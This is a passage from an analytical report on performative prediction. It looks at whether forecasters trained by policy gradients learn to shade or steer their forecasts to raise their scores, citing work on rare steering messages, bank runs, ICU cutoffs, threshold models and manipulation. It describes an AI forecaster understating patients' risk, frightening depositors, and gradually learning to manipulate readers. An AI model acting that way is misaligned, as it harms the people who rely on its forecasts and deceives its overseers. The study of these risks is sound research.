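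Most turnout experiments are far too small to detect such effects. If about half the participants would vote anyway, an experiment would need about 12 million people just to reduce the noise to the size of the one-in-1,700 effect, and about half a million for the one-in-350 effect. Finding no effect on turnout therefore doesn't rule out slopes large enough to distort a forecaster's best report by a fraction of a point or more. Even finding a fall in turnout doesn't establish a slope for the winner, because the two sides' losses may cancel.

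Outside elections, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang cite evidence that price predictions on the property website Zillow affect sale prices, but they don't say how large the effect is. When the outcome is a price, the formula uses the variance left unexplained by the forecast and other known facts in place of q(1 − q). If sale prices typically differ from their expected value by 5%, and published estimates contain random variation of 1%, it takes 62,500 sales for a slope of 0.02 to be as large as its standard error.

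The number of outcomes a forecaster can observe may therefore matter as much as the slope. A forecaster of governors' races would never see 8,400 races. A property website could reach 62,500 sales much sooner, and an app that gives each of a million users a separate forecast could collect 210,000 outcomes in a single round.

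## Steering that needs a rare action

A forecaster with marginal influence gets a little evidence about that influence from every forecast it publishes. When influence depends on a particular message, the forecaster gets no evidence until it writes the message and somebody reads it, but the evidence is then strong. In the earlier eight-rollout example, a message raised an event's chance from 70% to 95%. If the model samples one rollout per question, a 95% forecast with that message beats the usual average score of −0.21 nineteen times out of twenty. A few such cases would be enough to learn from, but they may take a very long time to occur.

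### How fast a rare message spreads

A language model turns scores called logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Real logits belong to single tokens, but treating a whole message as one output with one logit, θ, simplifies the calculation. Let π be the message's probability, π₀ its probability before training, and Δ the amount by which its average reward exceeds an ordinary output's.

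1. The average reward is r + πΔ, where r is the average reward of an ordinary output.
2. Raising θ slightly raises π by π(1 − π) times as much.
3. The derivative of the average reward with respect to θ is therefore π(1 − π)Δ, which is almost exactly πΔ when the message is rare.

Counting rollouts gives the same answer. A fraction π of them contain the message, and each of those pushes θ up by about Δ times the step size, so the average push is about πΔ times the step size. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that, for any number of actions, each action's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average.

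While the message is rare, π grows in proportion to e^θ, so its own rate of change is π²Δ. The solution is

1/π = 1/π₀ − Δt,

where t is the number of rollouts times the step size. The right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(π₀Δ). The approximation fails shortly before then, because the message is no longer rare. Half of this escape time goes on the first doubling of π.

The steering message in the example has an advantage of 0.1625. With a step size of 1 and every rollout published, these are the results:

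| Initial probability | Chance of appearing in 51,200 rollouts | Rollouts until the message is common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 62,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 620,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 6.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.005% | 6.2 billion |

The GPT-OSS-120B run produced 51,200 rollouts, all about events that no message could have affected. If a run of that size used open questions and published one rollout in eight, readers would have a 0.6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million message. A larger step size would make the message's probability rise faster after it first appears, but that first appearance would still take a million rollouts on average.

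Marginal influence can therefore affect training first, even when its advantage is much smaller. With a slope of 0.02, the signal equals the noise after about 210,000 outcomes. A message with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled in each rollout has only a 19% chance of appearing in that many rollouts, although its advantage is thousands of times larger than any available from the slope.

The escape formula treats the message as a separate output, which it isn't in a language model. A plea can have many effective wordings, and π₀ should be their total probability. Training on other outputs also changes the parameters that produce the message, so its probability can rise or fall before it first appears. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which shared parameters break a convergence guarantee that holds when each action has its own logit. The formula is a rough guide to how rarity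 slows learning, but its exact numbers may not hold for language models.

### Plateaus and the base model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model already trained on a large body of text. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures such a model by its coverage, the number of attempts it needs on average to produce a best response. For one question, this is 1/π, where π is the probability that an attempt produces a best response. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a batch without a success gives an estimated gradient of zero. Brier rewards do produce a gradient in such a batch, but it contains no information about what an unseen message would earn.

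A good response can also become rare during training. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, the average reward rises steadily while the best response's probability falls to almost nothing. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse and prove that it happens with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent it, because any penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare during training.

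In an example from Mei and Osband, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The second-best action's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the action is five times as common and nearly as good. Training moves towards the second-best action and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

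For a forecaster, the steering message could be the best action, an accurate forecast the second best, and a careless guess the worst. As the model learned to forecast accurately, accurate forecasts would become more likely relative to the steering message. Ordinary training could therefore make steering rarer than it was in the base model, which makes the exploration argument stronger than a simple count of rollouts does.

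*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a similar trap in multi-step reasoning. A poor base model sometimes reaches the right answer through incorrect steps, and training reinforces those steps instead of the correct ones. Whether training succeeds depends on how often the base model initially chose the correct step. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats a trained model as the base model restricted to the strategies that training reinforced. If none of those strategies solves a new problem, the base model can do better given enough attempts. On this account, training would remove a steering strategy that it never reinforced.

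The same limits stop models from learning difficult mathematics, so developers are working to overcome them. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) show a model part of a worked solution when all its attempts fail. If the hint leads to a better answer, they train the model to produce that answer without the hint. They also analyze a simplified setting with two possible responses, where p₀ is the initial chance of success. Ordinary group training there takes time of order at least 1/p₀, while training with hints takes time of order log(1/p₀). If p₀ is one in a million, 1/p₀ is a million and log(1/p₀) is about 14, though each is multiplied by a constant and the constants may differ. In their simulation, group training without hints succeeded on the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

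Supervised training on text containing messages that frighten depositors could have much the same effect as giving a forecaster hints about frightening them, which presumably no developer would do. Razin and colleagues found a similar difference between policy gradients and supervised training, and in their setting the squared reward spread of a rare success is proportional to its probability. If a forecaster learns from market commentary that tells readers to sell or withdraw their money, its π₀ for such advice may be far above one in a million. The exploration argument depends heavily on π₀, which nobody can work out from the reward rule alone.

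Other remedies for plateaus do less for very rare actions. Huang and colleagues prove that a developer can preserve coverage by keeping a strong penalty for straying from a reference point and regularly resetting that point to the latest model. The number of samples still depends on the base model's coverage, which is a million for a one-in-a-million message. Mei and Osband give more weight to updates from actions that are both unlikely and better than average. Their bound on the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the dominant action's probability and the best action's. But it also contains a factor of one over the total initial probability of all actions except the dominant one, so it remains large if the model almost always does the same thing.

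Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps less in practice than in theory when successes are rare. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, this division gives the gradient a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. When p is one in a million, the factor is about 0.001, a thousand times larger than p. But the formula uses the standard deviation over all possible rollouts. In practice, more than 99.999% of groups of eight would contain no success and so produce no update. When a group does contain one success, the division only triples that rollout's advantage.

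### A cutoff some distance from the usual forecast

Influence can also appear when a forecast crosses a cutoff. A policy gradient responds to the average reward over the forecasts the model samples, and averaging smooths out a sudden jump in reward. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that sampling from a normal distribution smooths the reward the way heat diffusion smooths a sharp temperature difference. The variance σ² corresponds to time, so a larger variance gives a smoother curve.

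A jump adds its height times the density of sampled forecasts at the cutoff to the average update. If the expected reward jumps by h at a distance d above the mean forecast, this is

hφ(d/σ)/σ,

where φ(z) = 0.399e^(−z²/2) is the normal density. Under the Brier reward, h equals the jump in the event's probability times the stake at the cutoff.

With a mean forecast of 70%, a spread of five points and h = 0.1, the gradient from the jump falls off very quickly:

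| Cutoff | Distance in spreads | Gradient from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.11 |
| 85% | 3 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.000003 |

At the same forecast, a constant slope of 0.02 contributes 0.008, whatever the spread. The jump contributes about 60 times as much as the slope when the cutoff is at 75%, roughly the same amount at 85%, and about 1/2,700 as much at 95%.

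A small gradient from a jump may never move the forecast to the cutoff, because the accuracy part pulls the other way. Suppose, though, that an event has a 70% chance for every forecast below a cutoff of 80%, and h = 0.1, which means crossing the cutoff raises the event's chance to about 87%. The average update is then positive all the way, and the mean forecast crosses the cutoff and settles near 91%.

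If the cutoff is at 85%, the same h raises the chance to about 84%. A forecast just above the cutoff would score −0.13 on average, much better than the −0.21 for an honest 70%. Yet the mean forecast stops at about 70.7%, where the accuracy part cancels the small gradient from the jump. More training doesn't help unless noise in the updates or a wider spread moves the forecast past the cutoff. The exploration argument works well here, even though the higher-scoring forecast is only 15 points away and is not unusual.

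The gradient from a jump at distance d is largest when the spread equals d. A spread of 25 points would raise the gradient for the 95% cutoff from 0.000003 to about 0.1. But that much spread worsens the average Brier score of honest forecasts by 0.0625, so training tends to narrow it. When Wang and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to stand, too little variation left the reward too jagged to follow, and too much smoothed away the best solution.

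### The intensive care unit

Accuracy training keeps the forecast away from the 85% cutoff because 70% is an accurate forecast. In Hudson's hospital no forecast is accurate, so the same training leads straight to the cutoff. Extra care for patients with a forecast above 70% lowers their risk of death from 90% to 20%. The expected Brier loss, which is minus the expected reward, is

- (p − 0.9)² + 0.09 for forecasts up to 70%
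- (p − 0.2)² + 0.16 for forecasts above 70%.

The first expression falls as the forecast rises, reaching 0.13 at 70%. Just above that cutoff, the loss jumps to 0.41 and keeps rising. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care for the patient, and it understates the risk by 20 points.

Retraining never produces this forecast. If the hospital starts by forecasting 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die, so a model refitted to the results forecasts 20%. The next patients then get no extra care and 90% die, so the following model forecasts 90% again. The expected losses alternate between 0.65 and 0.58, far above the 0.13 at the cutoff.

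However, this failure is better for the patients. Retraining leads to an average death rate of 55% over two rounds, compared with 90% under the best-scoring forecast. A hospital that compared forecasting systems only by their Brier scores would choose the one with the higher death rate.

Farina and Perdomo give a general version in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also cite a real case in which the graduation chances of public school students in Wisconsin jump at a cutoff. The convergence theorem in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, doesn't apply to such cases because it assumes that small changes in the model cause suitably small changes in the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable random mixture of models can exist even when no single model is stable.

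Medical risk scores already have a milder form of this problem. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) describe what happens when developers refit a score that doctors have been using to choose treatments. The developers fit the new score to data from patients whose outcomes the old score helped to change, so its probabilities are wrong once it replaces the old one. Repeated updates can make performance worse even if the fitting method improves.

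Hudson's hospital could ask for separate forecasts with and without extra care, but that doesn't solve the problem by itself. The honest forecasts are a 20% risk with extra care and a 90% risk without it, and their expected losses are 0.16 and 0.09. Hudson points out that if the hospital scores only the forecast for the treatment it chooses, the forecaster does best by claiming that the risk would exceed 90% with extra care, so that the hospital withholds it.

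### When the lever pays one step later

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports some of the earliest experiments on whether learning systems exploit their influence over their own data. It introduces two small tests, each of which gives the learner a way to make later steps easier by doing worse in the current one. A learner passes if it does not do this.

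The task in the supervised test was to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. Predicting zero for both minimized the expected squared error on the current step. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number raised that error by at least 0.25, but it also made the other number exactly zero on the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

The reinforcement learning test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played against its own previous move:

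| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raised the current step's reward by ½ but lowered the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating would earn 0 per step, and always defecting would earn −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to ignore future rewards, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

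Ordinary gradient descent passed the supervised test, and REINFORCE passed the prisoner's dilemma. Both methods often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

The failures occurred even when replacement followed every step, so a longer time horizon couldn't be the only cause. The researchers attribute them to a correlation between a learner's current and recent behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so has a better current reward. In their example, five learners are cooperating. If one switches to defection, it earns ½ and the program copies it over a second learner. On the next step the copy earns ½, but the original now faces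 the effect of its earlier defection and earns −½. The program replaces the original with the copy, the cycle repeats, and defection never spreads to the other three.

To test the other explanation, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

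Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the best, failed in 10 of 30 runs with no population, cooperating most of the time. This behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The learner started in a cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting setup, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings and eliminated the Q-learning failures. With ten learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

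The remedy didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic and users who disliked the recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect.

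The successes of ordinary training do not support the exploration argument, because the learners already explored enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, about two thirds of them started with a chance of cooperating between 27% and 73%, so they tried both actions often. The problem was credit assignment, which means working out which action caused which reward, because REINFORCE never credited an action with the reward on the next step.

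If the benefit had arrived in the same step as the cost, cooperation would have been worth ½ more than defection instead of ½ less. For a learner that starts at 50%, the average update would have been the same size but in the opposite direction. When a forecaster is scored on the event it influences, the cost and benefit do arrive together, because its forecast, influence and reward all belong to one episode. The tests are more relevant to a newspaper that forecasts the same bank every month. An alarming forecast in March might make April easier to predict, but training that scores each month separately would not reward the March forecast for that. A developer who kept the model with the best yearly total could still select for such forecasts.

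*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a later paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, explains some of these results. The researchers study learners that estimate the value of each action in environments that respond to the learner's whole policy. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it keeps exploring, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one in which every action is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. Steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't ratifiable, because defecting would always earn ½ more. The ten cooperative Q-learning runs had not settled in this sense. The estimated values of the two actions stayed almost equal, because the learner mostly repeated itself and so mostly saw the rewards of cooperating after cooperation.

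Sometimes a value learner can't settle on a policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where the traveller is more likely to go. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities with equal probability. A learner that always favours the action with the higher estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities, much like the retrained hospital model. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on this work with an agent that plans for the worst case in small problems of the same kind.

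In Hudson's 2025 experiments, a small neural network could influence a simulated decision-maker's choice in the same step in which it received its reward. The network predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and the decision-maker favoured the actions with the best predicted outcomes. The decision-maker's choice probabilities changed smoothly with the predictions, so the network could influence the choice without producing a rare output. When the training gradient included the predictions' effect on the choice, the network became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

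The influence also reinforced itself. If the network was badly wrong about an action, it could improve its score by making that action look unattractive, and training then discouraged any correction that would lead the decision-maker to choose that action. However, Hudson's training program could calculate exactly how the decision-maker would respond and differentiate through that response, whereas a newspaper's forecaster would have to learn its readers' responses from noisy outcomes.

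## Thresholds in individuals and smooth responses in crowds

The response at Hudson's hospital jumps at 70% because one protocol covers every patient. Depositors each have their own threshold. One might withdraw money at a published forecast of 45% and another only at 80%, so a one-point rise in the forecast crosses just a few thresholds. Whether influence is marginal or all-or-nothing therefore depends less on the event than on how many people respond to the forecast and how much their thresholds differ.

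### A thousand small jumps

Suppose 1,000 readers each withdraw their money once the forecast passes a personal threshold. The thresholds are evenly spaced between 40% and 90%, and each withdrawal raises the probability of a run by 0.00002. Each percentage point of forecast then contains 20 thresholds, so raising the forecast by 0.01 raises the probability by 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004. The slope is

α = 0.0004/0.01 = 0.04.

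Strictly speaking, this response curve is a step function with steps a twentieth of a point wide, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. But a policy gradient compares sampled forecasts. If their spread is five points, two rollouts typically differ by more than five points and have over a hundred thresholds between them.

The earlier formula for jumps gives the same answer. For a mean forecast of 70%, a single reader with a threshold at 70% adds about 0.00006 to the average update. All 1,000 readers together add 0.016, which is what (2p − 1)α gives for a smooth curve with a slope of 0.04. If 70% is the fixed point, the best report is about 70.9%, and the signal equals the noise after about 52,500 outcomes. Those outcomes don't reveal any individual reader's threshold, and the smooth-curve formula doesn't require it.

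### One threshold, blurred

A single person can also produce a smooth curve, if that person doesn't always act at the same forecast. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulate people who join a crowd when enough others have joined. Earlier models had each person act for certain once the crowd reached the threshold. Macy and Evtushenko use a logistic curve instead, in which the probability of acting is

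1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already taking part, both in percent. A large m gives an almost perfect step. At m = 0.2, a person acts half the time when L equals T, and deviates from the step 3% of the time on average.

The same formula works with a published forecast in place of L. For example, one large depositor might have a threshold of 95% and raise the probability of a run by 11 points by withdrawing. With a sharp threshold, the gradient from this effect was 0.000003 for a forecaster at 70% with a five-point spread. With m = 0.2, the depositor withdraws in about 0.7% of cases at a forecast of 70% and 5% of cases at 80%. The influence part of the gradient at 70% is then about 0.006, some 2,000 times as large, so training can follow an influence that exploration would almost never have found with a sharp threshold.

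That figure depends heavily on m, which Macy and Evtushenko chose for their simulations and did not measure. At m = 1, which they describe as nearly deterministic, the blur adds almost nothing at 70%.

Averaging across questions can also smooth out thresholds. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, f averages over any circumstance that the forecaster is uncertain about. Suppose every bank has one large depositor whose withdrawal adds two points to the chance of a run, and whose threshold could be anywhere between 40% and 90%. A forecaster that can't tell the banks apart faces an average slope of 0.04, just as it does with 1,000 small depositors at one bank. If it can work out each depositor's threshold from the bank's documents, it faces a jump at each bank instead of a smooth curve.

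### When the jump survives

Averaging smooths the response to a forecast only when people have different thresholds, and a single decision-maker may have just one. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a hypothetical owner whose company makes $100,000 a year in profit. The owner asks a capable AI to forecast next year's profit, and it predicts zero. Assuming that the AI has foreseen some disaster, the owner closes the company, which makes the forecast correct. A forecast of slightly lower profit than usual would presumably not have led the owner to close a small part of the company.

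A written rule leaves even less variation to smooth the response. The social-distancing rule in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* applies to millions of people, but they don't decide separately, so their number doesn't make the response more gradual.

Thresholds can also bunch together. If all 1,000 readers in the first example withdrew at exactly 80%, their total influence would still be two points, but it would come in one jump. For a mean forecast of 70% and a spread of 2.5 points, that jump adds about 0.00006 to the average update, compared with 0.016 when the thresholds are evenly spaced. With a five-point spread it adds 0.013, which is close to the evenly spaced figure. The effect of the same readers on the average update can therefore depend heavily on how much the forecaster's rollouts vary. Some bunching seems likely,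 since people probably pay attention to round numbers such as 50%.

### Depositors who watch each other

So far, each reader has responded only to the newspaper. In a bank run, depositors also respond to the queue outside the bank, so withdrawals can jump even when depositors' thresholds are widely spread.

The standard account is Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which adapts an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. A person's threshold is the proportion of a group that must join in before that person does. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops after one broken window. The two crowds are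 nearly identical, so the outcome is very weak evidence of what their members wanted.

In general, if r(t) is the proportion taking part at time t, and F(x) is the proportion of people with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops where F(r) = r. This has the same form as the fixed-point condition for a forecast, except that the crowd responds to its own size instead of a published number.

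Granovetter also considered 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25. As the standard deviation rises, the final number of rioters grows slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The distribution of thresholds is smooth on both sides of the jump.

A forecast could push a crowd over such a point. Suppose that when the newspaper publishes a forecast of 30%, depositors' thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and that every extra 10 points in the forecast lowers all their thresholds by one point. In a large crowd, about 4% of depositors withdraw at a forecast of 30%, about 5% at 33%, and nearly all at 34%.

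But f is the probability of a run, not its size, and chance can make that probability smooth even if every run is all-or-nothing. Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. A crowd whose own thresholds were spread exactly evenly would always riot. Of the random crowds, 37% had nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% had one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half the crowds ended with at most one rioter, only because of who happened to be in them.

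If a forecast raised the share of people willing to start from 1.0% to 1.1%, the chance that a crowd of 100 contained at least one of them would rise from 63% to 67%. Although a single crowd either contains such a person or doesn't, a forecaster trained on many such events would find that the probability changes gradually.

Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in each person's behaviour makes the crowd's behaviour more predictable, because a cascade no longer depends on one particular person being present. In the crowd that lacks a person with threshold 1, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining after the first window breaks, at m = 0.2, so the gap no longer reliably stops the riot. Randomness also occasionally leads someone to start a riot when nobody's threshold is low enough.

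Copying among depositors can therefore leave f as a smooth curve that is very steep in places, rather than one with a jump. That steepness strongly affects where training ends.

### Two destinations on one smooth curve

The bank-run curve from Oesterheld and colleagues, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, is smooth everywhere:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The chance of a run rises most steeply when the forecast is near 53%, where each extra point in the forecast raises it by about 1.24 points. If the forecast starts at 55%, supervised updates lower it to 10%, while a policy gradient raises it to nearly 100%. The two parts of the policy gradient explain this difference.

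At a forecast of 55%, the chance of a run is

0.55 − 1.5 × 0.45 × (−0.05) × (−0.35) = 0.538.

The forecast is about 1.2 points too high, and it stays too high until it reaches 10%, so stop-gradient training keeps lowering it. If the developer refits the forecast to the observed frequency of runs each round, it falls below 11% after 14 rounds.

The full Brier gradient also includes the influence part, and at 55% this points the other way and is about five times as large:

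| Forecast | Chance of a run | Accuracy part | Influence part | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 8.2% | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 40% | 35.5% | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 55% | 53.8% | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.11 | +0.27 | +0.16 |

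With the full gradient, a forecast that starts above 51.6% rises to 100%, and one that starts below 51.6% settles at 3.1%. With stop-gradient training the dividing point is 60%, so the two methods lead to opposite outcomes for the bank when the forecast starts between 51.6% and 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the full gradient still raises a forecast from 55% to about 97%, where the chance of a run is about 94%, so the cap at 100% doesn't cause the difference.

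Along either route, the forecast stays within 5.4 points of the event's probability between 10% and 100%. An auditor who checked only calibration would find a modest error at every stage, whether the bank ended up with a 10% or a 95% chance of a run.

Even an honest forecaster could have a reason to prefer one outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between two others never scores best, which rules out 60% as the best-scoring forecast. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score −0.09 on average, so the Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a fairly safe bank to a probable run, or the reverse. If the upper fixed point were 91%, the forecaster would score better on the probable run.

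None of this can happen when influence is weak. A smooth response curve has only one fixed point if its slope stays below 1, so the 1,000 readers, with a slope of 0.04, cannot create a second. If the curve is a straight line with that slope, two rounds of retraining almost erase the effect of the starting forecast. Slopes above 1 make retraining unstable, but Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise it. The result is no longer an honest forecast, because the penalty pulls every prediction towards zero. A newspaper's forecast seems unlikely to produce a slope above 1 unless depositors are already watching each other closely.

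### What continuity guarantees

The 1954 proofs show that a continuous response curve has at least one fixed point, but not that it has only one or that the bank is safe at that point. Similarly, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling idealised the distribution of people's preferences as a smooth curve in his models of collective behaviour, and the main finding was that several equilibria may exist.

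Real crowds are finite, so their response curves may contain steps, but small steps do little harm. A curve that never falls still has a fixed point, because an upward jump cannot take it from above the diagonal to below it. A downward jump can, but some forecast next to the jump is then wrong by no more than the jump's height. If the 1,000 readers' actions each lowered the probability of a run by 0.00002, some forecast would still be correct to within 0.002 percentage points. Under the social-distancing rule, the single jump goes from 1 to 0, and even the best forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

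A conditional forecast can restore a correct answer there. The forecaster gives one probability of many infections if people distance and another if they don't. If the forecast affects infections only through distancing, publishing these probabilities doesn't change either of them. This would be harder for a crowd of depositors, because the forecaster would need a separate probability for every possible pattern of withdrawals.

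Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how far people believe published forecasts, because each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Supervised training avoids part of this problem because it can approach a fixed point through repeated corrections, without a formula for the curve. But the curve must stay roughly the same during training, and a newspaper's credibility may change with every forecast that turns out badly.

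Palacio-Vera's own model divides many small actors, each with a personal threshold, into two types. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, the outcome settles at one stable level, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If there are only trackers, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if no private forecast could have been, because the announcement settles what everyone expects.

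A forecast is correct where the response curve crosses the diagonal. A self-defeating curve falls as the forecast rises, so it can cross only once, and if it is continuous it has exactly one correct forecast. A rising curve may cross many times and so have many correct forecasts.

The guarantee that a correct forecast exists also depends on the market's overall response to the forecast being continuous. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Smooth behaviour by individual traders therefore does not by itself guarantee that the market as a whole has a correct forecast.

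### The perverse donor

*Predicting perverse donors*, by Stuart Armstrong, gives an example in which the response is continuous but the result is absurd. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the final donation, which can be anything from nothing to £2,000,000. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The results would be the same if the difference were a penny, or if the original cheque were for any other amount.

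Allowing approximate predictions doesn't restore the connection with what the donor originally intended. If an error of £1 is acceptable, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies. Their average is the original £1,000,000 only because Armstrong chose a cheque in the middle of the range.

The example works because its slope is exactly 1. Raising the prediction by £1 raises the donation by £1, so nothing pulls the donation back towards the original amount. Suppose the donor instead gives a weighted average of the prediction and the original £1,000,000, minus £1, where α is the weight on the prediction. The accurate prediction is then

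£1,000,000 − £1/(1 − α).

At α = 0.04, the forecasts end £1.04 below the original cheque. At 0.9 they end £10 below it, and at 0.99, £100 below. A tiny bias determines where forecasts end only if the slope α is extremely close to 1, which is a much stronger condition than continuity.

Suppose a forecaster meets many such donors and is penalised by the squared error of each prediction. Every prediction is £1 too high, so supervised updates lower it, and the forecasts drift down towards zero. Under the full gradient, this drift disappears. The accuracy part is −2, but lowering the prediction lowers the donation by the same amount, so the influence part is +2 and the two cancel. Every prediction from £1 upwards has the same score, so a policy gradient has no slope to follow until it samples predictions below £1. Although the donation responds smoothly to the prediction, a forecaster that starts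 at £1,000,000 gets no signal that £0 would score better, much as the exploration argument would suggest.

Armstrong doubts that many real donors behave like this, since most donations follow longer deliberation and are fairly fixed in size. Armstrong accepts that some forecasts do confirm themselves, notably in politics, but says this tends to happen when the outcome was already close.

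## Whether small influence grows into deliberate steering

Armstrong's larger worry, beyond perverse donors, is that a forecaster might gradually learn to manipulate people. Armstrong accepted in 2019 that a sudden leap to manipulation is unlikely, but argued that people already change their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts. Armstrong expects the system to learn which of these forecasts are most self-fulfilling, and so to gain experience of influencing people. Extreme manipulation would then extend what it was already doing. One commenter objected that a simple predictor couldn't discover new strategies, because the past data it learns from don't contain them. Armstrong replied that it might gradually learn to do so.

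The end point would be deliberate steering, where the forecaster chooses an output because of how readers will respond. A forecast of 27.5% for a bank whose true risk is 29.75% falls well short of that if training has only moved the number to where it scores best.

### What gradual learning requires

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. People read the forecasts before the events that training scores.
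2. The training method responds to influence. Supervised updates don't, and subtracting the group's mean cancels most or all of the reward for it.
3. Each small step towards manipulation improves the score at once, or at least doesn't lower it.
4. What the forecaster learns from weak influence helps it to use stronger kinds. Shading a bank forecast from 30% to 27.5% doesn't reveal which sentences would calm depositors.

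If the first two conditions hold, the argument turns on whether small steps pay and whether the skill carries over.

### Growth without a reward for influence

Influence can still grow under supervised updates, though nothing selects for it. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a purely predictive system would choose whichever self-confirming forecast was easiest to get right. In its example, a suspicious worker, Bob, asks the system what his colleague Alice will do. If it predicts she will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours and she denounces him. If it predicts she will support him, Bob makes peace and she supports him.

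The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system predicts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The outcomes then split 70 to 30, which matches what the system already predicts, so training does not favour support, even if support is easier to predict. Chance can still change the proportions. If each update moves the system's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, the system eventually settles on one prediction, which is the denunciation in 70% of cases. A policy gradient, by contrast, would steadily favour the prediction with the higher score.

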